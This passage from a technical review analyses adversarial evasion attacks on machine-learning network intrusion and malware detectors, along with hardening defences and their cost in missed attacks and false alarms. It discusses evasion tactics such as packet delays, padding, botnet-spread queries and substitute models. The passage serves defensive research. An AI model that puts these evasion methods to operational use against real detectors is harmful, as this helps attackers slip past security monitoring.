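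The six ordinary detectors were 96% or 97% accurate on unaltered traffic. Several attacks cut this roughly in half, but DeepFool lowered the accuracy of one recurrent network by almost 85%, and the Carlini–Wagner attack lowered that of another by 90%. Abou Khamis and Matrawy then hardened 30 models, one for each combination of dataset, network and attack. Accuracy under attack improved markedly, though less for some of the models trained on DeepFool or Carlini–Wagner examples.

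Abou Khamis and Matrawy tested each hardened model only on new examples from the attack it had trained on. Al-Dujaili and colleagues' malware detectors also did well on that test, including the one that failed against most other searches. The results are therefore much weaker evidence than one would expect from 30 models. Abou Khamis and Matrawy also give no false positive rates, and they show the accuracies after hardening only in a chart.

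The choice of features is also a problem. Each detector used only five, including the protocol or the service, converted to a number between 0 and 1. A gradient attack can move that number to a value between those of two protocols, which no packet can have.

The two researchers left tests against several attacks for later and took up the question in a 2024 conference paper, *Could Min-Max Optimization Be A General Defense Against Adversarial Attacks?* Matrawy (2025) lists that paper under "General defence?" in *Using Machine Learning in Network Security*, a lecture on the group's research, but does not give an answer.

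### Attackers who see only the verdict

Few attackers know a detector's parameters. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems and Defense Mechanisms*, Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras studied attackers who learn only whether each flow gets past the detector. They used CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a dataset of 16.8 million flows, 16% of them malicious, with 14 types of attack. They trained a simple feed-forward network, a convolutional network, and one that combined convolutional and recurrent layers. Each was 98.7% accurate at telling malicious flows from benign ones.

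Zhang and colleagues ran five black-box attacks on 50,000 malicious flows. The attacker could change 22 of the 65 features, each by up to 20%. Rules kept the values consistent; for example, a mean could not exceed the corresponding maximum. The best attack evaded the feed-forward network 35.7% of the time, and the most efficient needed only about 360 queries per success.

Zhang and colleagues describe the 22 features as time-based, but six of them count bytes or packets. The attacks changed several of those six the most, altering the number of forward packets per sub-flow by 11.5% on average and the gaps between packets by only about 2%. The result therefore does not show that an attacker can evade these detectors by timing alone. Some of the features also describe the victim's replies, which the attacker does not fully control. The researchers built no packets to check that traffic with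 the altered features could exist.

Evasion rates depended heavily on the type of malicious traffic, and also on the neural network. About 68% of flows from HOIC, a denial-of-service tool, evaded detection under most of the attacks, compared with almost none from Hulk, another such tool. Up to 99% of flows from SlowHTTPTest, which ties up web servers with slow requests, evaded the feed-forward network, but none evaded the convolutional one.

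### What the defences restored

Zhang and colleagues tried three defences. One, which they call ensemble adversarial training, is one-shot adversarial retraining. They attacked all three networks with FGSM and two multi-step versions of it, added 3.45 million successful examples to the training data, and retrained. They allowed the attacks to change any feature, so many of these examples probably do not correspond to valid traffic.

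Retraining reduced attack success only modestly. Zhang and colleagues write that the average attack success rate dropped to 5.78%, but their charts show that it dropped by 5.78 percentage points, to about 17%. One attack's success rate against the network with recurrent layers rose from 6.3% to 18.8%. Between 40% and 53% of the adversarial examples from before the retraining still evaded the retrained networks. The gradient attacks used in training evidently missed many of the weak points that the black-box attacks found.

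Zhang and colleagues found that a much simpler defence reduced attack success more than retraining did. When they let a flow through only if all three original networks classified it as benign, attack success fell to between 8.0% and 13.9%. Retraining the networks left that range almost unchanged and seems to have raised the combined detector's false positive rate from about 0.7% to 1.1%, judging by its precision, its recall and the share of malicious flows in the dataset.

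The third defence detects the attack's queries instead of the finished adversarial example. It stores recent flows from each network address and blocks an address that sends about 200 nearly identical flows. With this defence added, the success rate fell to about 6% for four of the attacks and to zero for the fifth.

Most of the remaining 6% seems to come from infiltration traffic, which the detectors mostly missed even before anyone altered it. Infiltration made up 10.4% of the test flows and evaded detection about 56% of the time, which accounts for 5.8 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues traced the weakness to a timing feature they had removed, and found that restoring it raised detection of infiltration above 97%. The combined defences therefore restored detection to nearly 100% for many types of traffic, but min-max training played no part in this and one-shot retraining played only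 a small part.

None of the attacks was designed to evade the query check. An attacker with a botnet could spread the queries over many addresses, so that no single address sent enough to be blocked. The attacker could instead query only a substitute detector, since about 70% of the examples that fooled the convolutional network also fooled the feed-forward one.

### Building the attack from valid packets

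Jin and Apostolaki (2024), in *Robustifying ML-powered Network Classifiers with PANTS*, made sure that every adversarial example was a possible packet sequence. Their system, PANTS, joins a gradient search to a constraint solver, which is a program that looks for values satisfying a list of logical and arithmetic conditions. It works in four steps:

1. PGD alters the features of a real flow until the classifier gets them wrong. For models without gradients, such as random forests, PANTS uses a search that estimates the gradient from the model's outputs.
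2. PANTS ranks the features by how far the search moved them.
3. Starting with the feature that moved most, it adds one target value at a time to the solver's conditions. The solver looks for a packet sequence with those values that also obeys network rules and stays within the attacker's abilities. If there is none, PANTS drops the latest target and tries the next.
4. PANTS recomputes the features of each sequence that the solver finds and checks whether the classifier really gets it wrong.

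Suppose a flow has three packets, with gaps of 10, 20 and 30 milliseconds before them. The attacker sends the first and third, and may delay them by a total of 12 milliseconds, which is 20% of the flow's duration. PGD sets two targets, a maximum gap of 45 milliseconds and an average gap of 23. The maximum has moved further, so PANTS tries it first. Reaching 45 would take at least 15 milliseconds of delay, so the solver finds no answer and PANTS drops that target. For the average, with delays d₁ and d₃, the conditions are:

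$$\frac{60 + d_1 + d_3}{3} = 23, \qquad d_1, d_3 \ge 0, \qquad d_1 + d_3 \le 12$$

Any delays that add up to 9 milliseconds satisfy the constraints. PANTS then has to test whether the resulting flow still fools the classifier, because the flow now has only one of the two properties that fooled it in feature space.

PANTS keeps only some of the targets because the solver would usually fail if it had to meet them all. PGD changes each feature separately, so the targets often contradict each other, for example with a minimum gap longer than the maximum. Long flows are also hard for the solver, so PANTS can split them into chunks and process the chunks in parallel.

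### How often valid traffic fooled the classifiers

Jin and Apostolaki considered two attackers. The first controls one end of the connection and can delay packets, pad them and inject up to 20 new ones. The second sits on the path between the two machines and can only delay packets in one direction. Neither may lengthen the flow by more than 20%, so that the application stays usable.

PANTS succeeded against 81% of flows for a feed-forward network, 94% for a convolutional network and 99.8% for a transformer. These figures are for the attacker at the end of the connection, and seem to come from the easiest of the three tasks to attack. Across all tasks, models and attackers, the median success rate was 35%, compared with 20% for Amoeba, an attack that learns by trial and error, and 10% for BAP, which trains a network to alter each packet.

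The three tasks are telling VPN traffic from other traffic, identifying which of 18 mobile apps produced a flow, and estimating the quality of a video call. The datasets for the first two are small, with 8,577 and 7,134 flows. None of the tasks is intrusion detection, although Jin and Apostolaki mention it as an application.

PANTS should also work on intrusion detectors, but someone would have to write extra conditions for each type of attack. A flood attack, for example, must still overwhelm its target after being delayed, whereas a delayed video call only has to remain usable. Some attacks also spread over many connections, which PANTS would have to alter together.

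### Hardening with valid traffic

Jin and Apostolaki compared standard min-max training with a gentler procedure. For the standard version, they used PGD to replace every training example with an altered one throughout training, which made the models more robust but less accurate on ordinary traffic. In the gentler procedure, which falls between one-shot retraining and min-max training, they attacked a finished model, added the resulting examples to the original training data, trained the model further, and repeated these steps.

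The gentler procedure's results depended heavily on the source of the examples. Adding PGD's feature vectors did not make the models more robust. Examples from Amoeba helped only against Amoeba, while examples from PANTS helped against both. The number of extra examples does not explain the gain, because the same amount of synthetic but unaltered traffic hardly helped.

Jin and Apostolaki argue that training on impossible examples reduces accuracy. Their experiment only partly supports this, because standard training differed from their procedure both in using impossible examples and in leaving out the original traffic. When they kept the original traffic and added PGD examples, accuracy seems to have held up, so leaving it out may have caused much of the loss. For malware, Lucas and colleagues' block training also used impossible examples alongside ordinary ones and kept the original detection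 rate.

After hardening, Jin and Apostolaki ran all three attacks again on the new models and retrained Amoeba against each one, which is a better test than reusing old examples. Training on PANTS improved robustness by an average of 52.7%, compared with 21.8% for training on Amoeba. These are presumably relative reductions in attack success, since in many cases the original success rate was too low to fall by that many percentage points. If so, attacks on the PANTS-trained models still succeeded nearly half as often as before, on average.

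Hardening slightly reduced accuracy, although Jin and Apostolaki describe the gain as free of any such loss. For VPN detection, the models' accuracy ranged from 89.0% to 94.0% before hardening and from 86.0% to 93.8% afterwards. Accuracy in app identification also fell by up to about three percentage points. A drop of this size could matter a great deal in intrusion detection if it came from extra false alarms, but Jin and Apostolaki do not report false positive rates.

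The protection extended to attackers with abilities not assumed in training. The researchers tested two of the app-identification models against 16 attackers with different abilities. One attacker could delay, pad and inject twice as much as the attacker used in training, and could also split packets. Against this attacker, the hardened feed-forward network was still 72% more robust than the original. As with Lucas and colleagues' larger displacement attacks on malware, most of the stronger attacker's changes were of a kind already used in training.

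PANTS takes far longer to generate examples than a feature-space search does, producing about 1.7 a second and 0.3 a second in the slowest cases. Hardening used between 1.16 and 180 examples per original flow, depending on the task, model and attacker. For the roughly 5,700 training flows in app identification, generating 1.16 examples per flow would take about an hour at the typical speed, and generating 180 would take about a week. Jin and Apostolaki call the process efficient because operators rarely retrain such classifiers, but they give no total training time. There would be less time for this search if an intrusion detector needed frequent updates.

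### Recent results on intrusion data

Like the first Carleton study, *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (Nasir, Javed and colleagues, 2026) used 82,332 records from UNSW-NB15, but it found much less robustness. The attacks could change each feature by up to 0.3 standard deviations. Under PGD, an ordinary network was 8.9% accurate, one with adversarial training was 28.7% accurate, and one using LARAR, the paper's own method, was 33.2% accurate. All three were between 94% and 95% accurate on unaltered traffic.

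Even these low figures are probably too high. The PGD search took ten steps of 0.01, so it could move a feature by at most 0.1 from its random starting point, although the limit allowed changes of up to 0.3 in either direction. Both hardened networks were slightly less accurate under single-step FGSM than under PGD. A well-run PGD search should reduce accuracy at least as much as FGSM within the same limit, so this one missed perturbations that would have reduced it further.

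LARAR adds a penalty to the training loss for each layer whose output shifts under attack, and learns the weight of each penalty during training. The weights started at 1 and ended at about −19. A negative weight turns the penalty into a reward, so larger shifts would lower the loss. The shifts still became smaller over time, but other parts of the loss must have caused that. The improvement of 4.5 percentage points over standard adversarial training may be real, but Nasir and colleagues' explanation for it does not fit their results.

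AbouKhamis and colleagues' hardened models missed at most 28.6% of altered attacks, whereas Nasir and colleagues' model with standard adversarial training misclassified 71% of altered inputs. Part of the difference arises because Nasir and colleagues also counted altered benign inputs, which an attacker has no reason to disguise. The two teams also used different features and searches. A robustness figure for UNSW-NB15 therefore means little without details of the exact attack and how errors were counted.

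*Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Raj, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) compared three ordinary detectors on ACI-IoT-2023, a dataset of 1.23 million flows from a network of smart devices. A random forest was 99.98% accurate on unaltered flows. Its accuracy fell by 73 percentage points when the attacker could change each feature by up to 0.01 standard deviations, even though the adversarial examples came from an attack on a different model. A convolutional network kept 95.5% accuracy under the same limit, so Raj and colleagues recommend convolutional networks.

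That advice is less certain because they gave the models each flow's identifier and timestamp as inputs. In a staged recording, each attack runs at a particular time, so a forest can reach near-perfect accuracy by learning the schedule, which a real defender would not know. The forest would then fail as soon as the timestamps moved slightly, but a real attacker cannot edit the time that the detector records. The collapse may therefore be due to these two inputs rather than to forests in general.

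### How old datasets inflate robustness

NSL-KDD revises a 1999 dataset, and UNSW-NB15 dates from 2015. Raj and colleagues cite an earlier warning that models trained on outdated or synthetic traffic often fail against modern attacks. The age of the data affects robustness figures as well as ordinary accuracy, because a detector can be very hard to trick into confusing two kinds of traffic that no longer occur.

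Laboratory recordings can also inflate measured robustness, because researchers usually run each attack with one tool and a few settings, which produces thousands of similar flows. Suppose a flood attack leaves 10,000 nearly identical records, and a random split puts 8,000 in the training set and 2,000 in the test set. Min-max training protects the area around each training record, and almost every test record lies inside one of those areas. The measured robustness will be high, but it applies only to that tool with those settings. In the blind-spot experiments on images, robustness was similarly lower away from the training data.

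Zhang and colleagues got better results when they repeated their tests on CICIDS2017, the predecessor of their main dataset. With their defences in place, the attack success rate was zero for every type of traffic except infiltration. They attribute the improvement to less varied traffic, which made the dataset easier to learn.

Average figures can also hide failures on rare attacks. The 50,000 malicious flows that Zhang and colleagues altered included only 24 of SQL injection, an attack that sends commands to a database through a web form. About half of those 24 evaded the unhardened networks, with almost no effect on the overall rate. ACI-IoT-2023 has five flows of one type of spoofing, too few for a reliable measurement.

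### How feature-only attacks inflate robustness

Attacks that change only the feature vector can distort the results both before and after hardening. Before hardening, impossible examples make the ordinary detector look more vulnerable than it is. In tests by Matrawy's group, one attack changed a host's address from 172.31.66.5 to 172.31.66.0, which denotes the whole network rather than any machine on it. Another changed the port from 443, used for secure web traffic, to 442, which a firewall would probably block. Others put TCP flags in UDP packets, which have no such flags. Grini and colleagues found that discarding invalid examples removed at least half of the harm from most attacks. So when a detector's accuracy recovers from near zero after hardening, part of the recovery comes from resisting attacks that could never have happened.

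Tests of hardened detectors usually limit how much each feature can change. This excludes larger changes that are possible, such as a botnet padding its messages to twice their length, so the tests measure robustness only against small changes.

The detector may also learn to recognise impossible values. Suppose the features record TCP as 0, UDP as 0.5 and ICMP as 1, and the defender alters only malicious flows during training, as AbouKhamis and colleagues did. A gradient step changes some of the zeros to 0.1. Benign flows contain only the three codes, so the model can learn that any other value means an attack. It will then do very well against new examples from the same search, which also contain impossible values, but this won't help it against a real attacker because real traffic never contains them.

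Training a detector on feature vectors and testing it on valid traffic can reveal this shortcut. Dyrmishi and colleagues' botnet detectors passed such a test, so training on impossible examples can teach a detector something useful. But both of their attacks relied mainly on the same feature, and an attack that relied on other features could give a different result.

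## The price in missed attacks and false alarms

Hardening can make a detector less accurate on undisguised files and traffic. This may lead to more false alarms or more missed attacks, depending on the threshold. Security teams usually decide first how many false alarms they can handle, so most of the additional errors are missed attacks.

### Why the false positive rate comes first

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a small computer network that produces 1,000,000 log records a day. Two intrusions a day leave ten records each, so only 2 records in 100,000 belong to an attack. Bayes' theorem gives the share of alarms that are real:

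$$P(I \mid A) = \frac{P(I)\,P(A \mid I)}{P(I)\,P(A \mid I) + P(\neg I)\,P(A \mid \neg I)}$$

Here I means that a record belongs to an intrusion and A means that it raises an alarm, so P(A | I) is the true positive rate and P(A | ¬I) is the false positive rate.

If the detector catches every intrusion and has a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms are real. Cutting the true positive rate to 70% lowers that share only to 58%. Raising the false positive rate to 1 in 1,000 lowers it to 2%, even if the detector still catches every intrusion. The false positive rate has the larger effect because benign records far outnumber intrusions.

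Axelsson assumed that operators could tolerate half of all alarms being false, and thought even this was generous. The evidence came from studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, because nobody had run such experiments in intrusion detection. Several of the detectors Axelsson reviewed had false positive rates 10 to 1,000 times too high for the example network.

### What hardening costs in a day

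Suppose an organisation checks 1,000,000 items a day, 1,000 of them malicious, and sets its threshold so that 0.1% of benign items raise an alarm. The table uses the true positive rates that Lucas and colleagues measured before and after training on three attacks together.

| | Original detector | Hardened detector |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 96.1% | 91.2% |
| Malicious items caught | 961 | 912 |
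| Malicious items missed | 39 | 88 |
| False alarms | 999 | 999 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 49.0% | 47.7% |

Hardening makes the detector miss 49 more attacks a day, whether or not anyone attempts evasion. The defender could lower the threshold until the hardened detector catches 961 attacks again, but it would then raise more than 999 false alarms.

The benefit depends on how many malicious items attackers have disguised. Let q be that share, and suppose that all of them use displacement, which moves blocks of code around in the file. Its success rate fell from 90% to 14% after the combined training. If these rates hold for all malware, the original detector catches 961(1 − q) + 100q items a day and the hardened one 912(1 − q) + 860q. The two are equal when

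$$49(1-q) = 760q, \qquad q = \frac{49}{809} \approx 6.1\%$$

Hardening therefore does more good than harm if attackers disguise more than about 61 of the 1,000 malicious items. This threshold is higher for attacks against which hardening helps less. The success rates below for displacement and appending are averages over the three limits on file growth.

| Attack | Success before | Success after | Break-even share |
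|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | 90% | 14% | 6.1% |
| Appending | 84% | 21% | 7.2% |
| Replacement | 26% | 13% | 27.4% |
| The best of the three against each detector | 90% | 21% | 6.6% |
| Changes left out of training | 77% | 51% | 15.9% |

These shares are rough because the success rates come from 100 easily detected files and may differ for other malware. The calculation also weights every miss equally. If a disguised attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, perhaps because the attacker has chosen a valuable target, the break-even share for displacement drops to 0.6%.

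Estimating q is hard because a successful evasion raises no alarm. In the phishing study that NIST recounts, about 2% of the uncertain samples (100 of 4,600) were adversarial, but the attackers used simple image edits. A defender who faces mostly ordinary malware could easily lose more from this kind of hardening than they gain.

The same calculation can be used to identify a bad defence. Lucas and colleagues also tried hiding a random 25% of a program's executable bytes from the detector. Displacement's success rate fell from 86% to 65%, but the true positive rate fell from 96% to 56%, so the defence would reduce total misses only if attackers disguised more than about two-thirds of all malware. The combined training had reached a true positive rate of only 83.8% after 10,000 batches, so stopping it there would mean 123 extra misses a day instead of 49. The team's later block training left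 ordinary detection unchanged, so it would reduce total misses if attackers disguised any malware at all.

### Strong and weak features

Some loss of accuracy may be unavoidable. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves this for an artificial task much like the one Tramèr and Boneh used to study conflicts between attacks. In this task, one strong feature is +1 or −1 and matches the true label with probability p. Each of d weak features is drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of η for one class and −η for the other.

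With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature is right only 51% of the time, but the average of all 10,000 is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 moves the expected average from 0.03 to −0.03, so a classifier that relies on the average is almost always wrong. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

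Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with ordinary accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p), which is 19δ in this example. A classifier with at least 99% ordinary accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy.

Suppose a malware detector examines an item whose strong feature points to malware and whose weak features point to benign software. Without an attack, the item is almost certainly one of the 5% of benign items with a misleading strong feature. Under attack, it could also be one of the 95% of malicious items with a correct strong feature, whose weak features the attacker has altered. The detector cannot distinguish the two cases because it receives the same kind of vector in both.

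Flagging all such items catches the disguised malware but gives a false positive rate of 5%. To keep that rate at 0.1%, the detector can flag at most 2% of these items. It then catches no more than 1.9% of the disguised malware, so it has almost no robustness in this task.

The theorem applies to every type of classifier and holds even with unlimited data. But it assumes that the strong feature is sometimes wrong and that the attacker can alter all the weak features at once. A detector with enough reliable features that attackers cannot change would avoid the conflict. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves a similar loss with unlimited data for a simplified kind of neural network, in all but one special case.

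In experiments on images, Tsipras and colleagues found that hardening could improve ordinary accuracy when there were few training examples, most clearly for handwritten digits. With more examples, ordinary training gave higher accuracy than hardening, presumably because it could then make good use of weak features.

### Errors near the decision boundary

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into two parts:

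$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

The natural error R_nat is the share of inputs the classifier gets wrong without an attack. The boundary error R_bdy is the share it gets right but that an allowed change can push across the decision boundary. The equation holds for any classifier, so it does not by itself imply that lowering one part must raise the other.

An example in the same paper shows that this can happen. It divides the line from 0 to 1 into segments of length ε, with labels that alternate from one segment to the next. A classifier can label every unaltered point correctly, but an attacker who can move points by ε can then fool it every time. Always giving the same answer produces errors half the time, with or without an attack.

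Zhang and colleagues also proved an upper bound on the robust error and showed that, under standard conditions on the loss, no tighter bound holds for all data and all classifiers. From it they derived a training method, TRADES, which minimises:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\varphi\big(f(X)Y\big) + \max_{X'} \varphi\big(f(X)f(X')/\lambda\big)\right]$$

Here f is the classifier's score, Y is the label (+1 or −1), X′ ranges over the allowed alterations of X, and φ is a loss that is small when its argument is large and positive. The term with Y penalises wrong answers on unaltered inputs, and the term with X′ penalises answers that change under attack. Increasing λ favours ordinary accuracy over robustness.

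TRADES thus lets a defender adjust the trade-off through λ, but λ does not set the false positive rate. The defender still has to train models with several values of λ and compare their true positive rates at the threshold they intend to use.

### Whether the classes are far enough apart

Both artificial tasks have classes that overlap or touch. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that classes of real images are separated. If inputs from different classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier can assign each input to the nearest class and make no errors, even when an attacker moves the input by up to r.

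Yang and colleagues measured the distances between images with different labels in four datasets. In CIFAR-10, the closest two such training images were 0.212 apart, nearly seven times the usual attack limit of 0.031. They therefore attribute the loss of accuracy to current training methods. Their finding that adding dropout to two robust training methods improved both ordinary and robust accuracy supports this explanation.

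Malware and benign programs may have no such gap between them. Suppose a benign program has all of a malicious program's features and a few more. If an attacker can add those extra features to the malware, the two programs will have the same feature vector, and no detector can classify both correctly. Measured distances also suggest that the gap is missing. Yang and colleagues' argument requires changes of no more than half the gap, but in Dyrmishi and colleagues' Windows tests, AIMED's changes averaged 42 times the distance to the nearest benign example. A defender may be able to restore the gap by adding features to the detector that attackers cannot easily change, but more training on the existing features will not restore it.

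Some evidence suggests that separation between classes matters for malware too. Bostani and colleagues often got better ordinary and robust results on the larger of their two Android datasets, where two-dimensional plots showed the classes further apart. But that dataset also had less drift and a stricter rule for labelling apps malicious (15 antivirus detections instead of four), so the cause is uncertain.

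Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) give a more general reason for optimism in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*. They proved that, if the model is flexible enough, the boundary of the best robust classifier lies within a multiple of √ε of the best ordinary classifier's boundary, or within a multiple of ε for smooth boundaries.

Morris and colleagues describe Tsipras and colleagues' result as one about linear classifiers, but the theorem covers all classifiers. The two results are compatible because Morris and colleagues assume that the data have a continuous density, while the strong feature in Tsipras and colleagues' task takes only two values. Morris and colleagues' guarantee also concerns the distance between boundaries, not the number of errors. It is most informative for small changes, but malware authors can make large ones.

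### Why robust training needs more data

Even if a classifier that is both accurate and robust exists, it may be hard to learn. With a finite dataset, Morris and colleagues' guarantee may require up to 1/ε³ᵈ examples for d features, ignoring constants. For ten features and ε = 0.1, that is 10³⁰ examples. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the theory gives little reason to count on that for a detector with thousands of features.

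Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that some tasks really do need more. In their main model, each class is a round cloud of points with normally distributed noise, and the noise is low enough that one training example gives an ordinary error of at most 1%. Under an ℓ∞ attack of size ε, the number of examples needed for a robust error of at most 1%, n, satisfies:

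$$\frac{c}{\log d} \le \frac{n}{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}} \le c'$$

Here c and c′ are constants. For a fixed ε, robust learning needs about √d times as many examples, ignoring constants and the logarithm, where √d is 100 for 10,000 features. One example gives only a rough estimate of the direction that separates the classes. The errors in this estimate largely cancel out on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can exploit them all at once. No training algorithm can avoid the need for extra data.

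The result depends on the kind of data. In a second model, where each feature is +1 or −1, Schmidt and colleagues proved that linear classifiers need many more examples to resist attack, but that rounding each feature to +1 or −1 before classifying makes the extra examples unnecessary. Rounding works because the attacker can make only small changes, which rounding erases. It would not help a malware detector with binary features, since adding a permission to an app changes the corresponding feature completely.

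Some of the extra data can be unlabelled. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) separated the robust error into ordinary accuracy and stability, which is whether the answer stays the same under attack. Measuring stability requires no labels, and their training method improved robustness on two image datasets. This could suit malware detection, where new files arrive long before reliable labels. However, stability training on a file the detector has misjudged would reinforce the mistake, and a defender who wants to alter only malware has to know which files are malicious.

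In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved for two simple data models that extra training examples can widen the gap in ordinary accuracy between robust and ordinary classifiers before eventually narrowing it. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) reports that more data can even lower a robust model's accuracy on unaltered inputs. A defender who enlarges the training set should therefore measure ordinary detection again.

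### When detectors seem to keep their accuracy

Tests on real detectors suggest that adversarial training often reduces ordinary detection performance only slightly. Bostani and colleagues' neural networks kept their F1 scores, and their linear models' scores fell little when trained on realisable examples. Training on working apps generated by EvadeDroid raised one network's F1 score from 88.9% to 90.4%. Jin and Apostolaki's traffic classifiers lost at most about three percentage points of accuracy after training on valid packet sequences.

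A defender who has the resources for deep networks and realisable examples should probably use both. But F1 and accuracy are poor measures of what the defender loses. In the example with 1,000,000 items a day, the 49 extra misses lower accuracy by only 0.005 percentage points.

F1 is more sensitive to missed malware, but it depends on how common malware is in the test set:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

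TP is the number of malicious items caught, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of malicious items missed. About a tenth of the apps in Bostani and colleagues' datasets are malicious, the same share as in the earlier example. The detector in that example caught 850 of 1,000 malicious apps and raised 90 false alarms on 9,000 benign ones, which gave it an F1 score of 88%. With the same error rates on the 1,000,000 daily items, it would catch 850 of the 1,000 malicious ones and raise 9,990 false alarms, and its F1 score would be 14%.

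F1 also describes the detector at a single threshold, and hardening can change the scores above it. Suppose the original and hardened detectors both catch 850 of 1,000 malicious apps with 90 false alarms, which gives each an F1 score of 88%. The defender then raises each threshold until only nine benign apps, or 0.1%, set off an alarm. The original might still catch 800 malicious apps. If hardening has given a few unusual benign apps very high scores, the hardened detector's threshold has to rise further, and it might catch only 600. With that loss, even a defence that cut an attack's success rate from 90% to 14% would reduce the total number of missed malicious apps only if attackers disguised more than about a fifth of all malware.

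## Attackers who adapt and defenders who retrain

A defender hardens a detector against attacks they run before deploying it, but attackers can respond once it is in use. Attackers can search more cleverly among the alterations the defender allowed for, or make alterations the defender left out. They can also keep testing new versions of their malware after each update to the detector.

McFadden and colleagues separate an attacker's capability set (the edits available) from the attacker's strategy (how the attacker chooses among them). When a new attack changes both, nobody can tell which change made it stronger. If a better strategy beats a hardened detector, the inner search used in training was too weak, and the defender can retrain with a stronger one. A stronger search may not help at all against a new kind of edit, because it still covers only the old perturbation set.

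### A better search among the same alterations

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, attacked eight Android malware detectors. One of them, PAD-SMA, combines a malware classifier with a second model that flags inputs unlike the training data, and trains both against a mixture of attacks. In earlier tests, its accuracy stayed above 83.45% under 15 gradient-based attacks that could change any number of features.

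Jafari and Shameli-Sendi argue that such tests are often too easy. Many attacks come from image research and produce fractions, which the tester then rounds crudely to zeros and ones. Testers also tend to run attacks for too few steps and use the same settings against every model. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi gave each attack 10,000 steps and tuned it to each detector. They also built σ-binary, a new search for the fewest changes to binary features that fool the detector.

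They used 23,196 apps from 2011 to 2018, about half of them malicious, and described each by 10,000 features. They report attacking 3,104 malicious test apps, although the fifth of the data set aside for testing should contain only about 2,300 of them. The table gives the share of malware that σ-binary disguised successfully and each detector's false positive rate on unaltered apps.

| Detector | False positive rate | At most 10 changes | At most 50 changes | No limit | Median changes needed |
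|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 3.13% | 94.75% | 100% | 100% | 4 |
| Trained with rFGSM | 6.45% | 51.35% | 92.01% | 99.45% | 10 |
| Trained with a mixture of attacks | 9.61% | 23.32% | 65.17% | 96.62% | 30 |
| PAD-SMA | 10.43% | 36.34% | 89.79% | 94.56% | 13 |

The network in the second row was trained with the search that did best in Al-Dujaili and colleagues' tests, and the one in the third row with Li and Li's combination of searches. Both kinds of training helped a great deal against small changes. The median successful attack had to change 30 features to fool the network trained with the combination, compared with four for the ordinary network. But with no limit on changes, almost all the malware got past every detector.

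Much of the evidence against PAD-SMA's robustness came from running known attacks more carefully. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi tried six older attacks on it, and the weakest succeeded 36.82% of the time. A version of PGD reached 79.90%, and σ-binary's success rate was another 15 percentage points higher. If their copy of PAD-SMA was comparable to the original, the earlier figure of 83.45% mostly reflected weak testing.

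The rounding method alone made a large difference. The Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded against PAD-SMA 8.25% of the time with the better of two common rounding methods and 36.82% of the time with the researchers' own method. The choice of attack mattered even more for the mixture-trained network. One version of PGD fooled it 32.76% of the time, so a defender who ran only that test would have reported a robust accuracy of about 67%, whereas robust accuracy under σ-binary was 3.38%.

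Running a search for longer may help an attacker less than choosing a better search method. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) reports that trying more candidate changes at each step of a gradient attack helped only up to a point, because the gradient had already found the most important positions.

### How much the attacker has to know

PAD-SMA did far better against an attacker who did not know about its second model. Such an attacker fooled the classifier every time, but the second model flagged 96.68% of the altered apps, so only 3.32% of the attacks succeeded. When the attacker knew about both models, 94.56% succeeded.

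Min-max training seems to account for the second model's success against uninformed attackers. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi also tested a similarly designed detector without min-max training in either model, and its second model flagged only 2.09% of the altered apps. Uninformed attackers succeeded between 61% and 94% of the time against three other detectors that had a second model but no min-max training.

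The figures suggest that keeping the second model secret would help a defender a lot while the secret lasted. But secrecy is a poor basis for claiming robustness, because an attacker who discovers the second model can get past almost the whole defence.

The σ-binary results assume an attacker who knows all the model's parameters, which few real attackers do. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi also changed only feature vectors and built no apps, so some of the vectors may not correspond to any working program. The results therefore show that some changes in the set can evade these detectors, but they do not predict how often real malware would escape.

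The figures for attacks with no limit on changes are the least informative for a defender, because an attacker who can change any feature can eventually make malware look identical to a benign app. The figures for 10 and 50 changes are more useful, though they count changed features, which don't correspond one-to-one with edits to an app.

In one respect, the table makes the defences look better than they are. A service that checked a million benign apps a day would get about 104,000 false alarms from PAD-SMA. If the defender raised the thresholds to bring false alarms down to a practical rate, every altered app that already escaped would still escape, and others might too. The hardened detectors also caught slightly more unaltered malware than the ordinary network did, so part of their apparent robustness may come from being more likely to label any app malicious.

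A better attack strategy also helps when attackers must modify real apps and can see only the detector's verdicts. McFadden and colleagues gave several attacks the same benign code to insert. Their learned attack, REPLICANT, succeeded 78.8% of the time on average against seven kinds of detector, a relative improvement of 20.9% to 39.2% over earlier attacks. It also beat a greedy attack against detectors hardened on that same greedy attack. Hardening a detector with a weak inner search can therefore leave it open to realisable attacks, as well as to feature vectors that no real app could produce.

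### Alterations the defender left out

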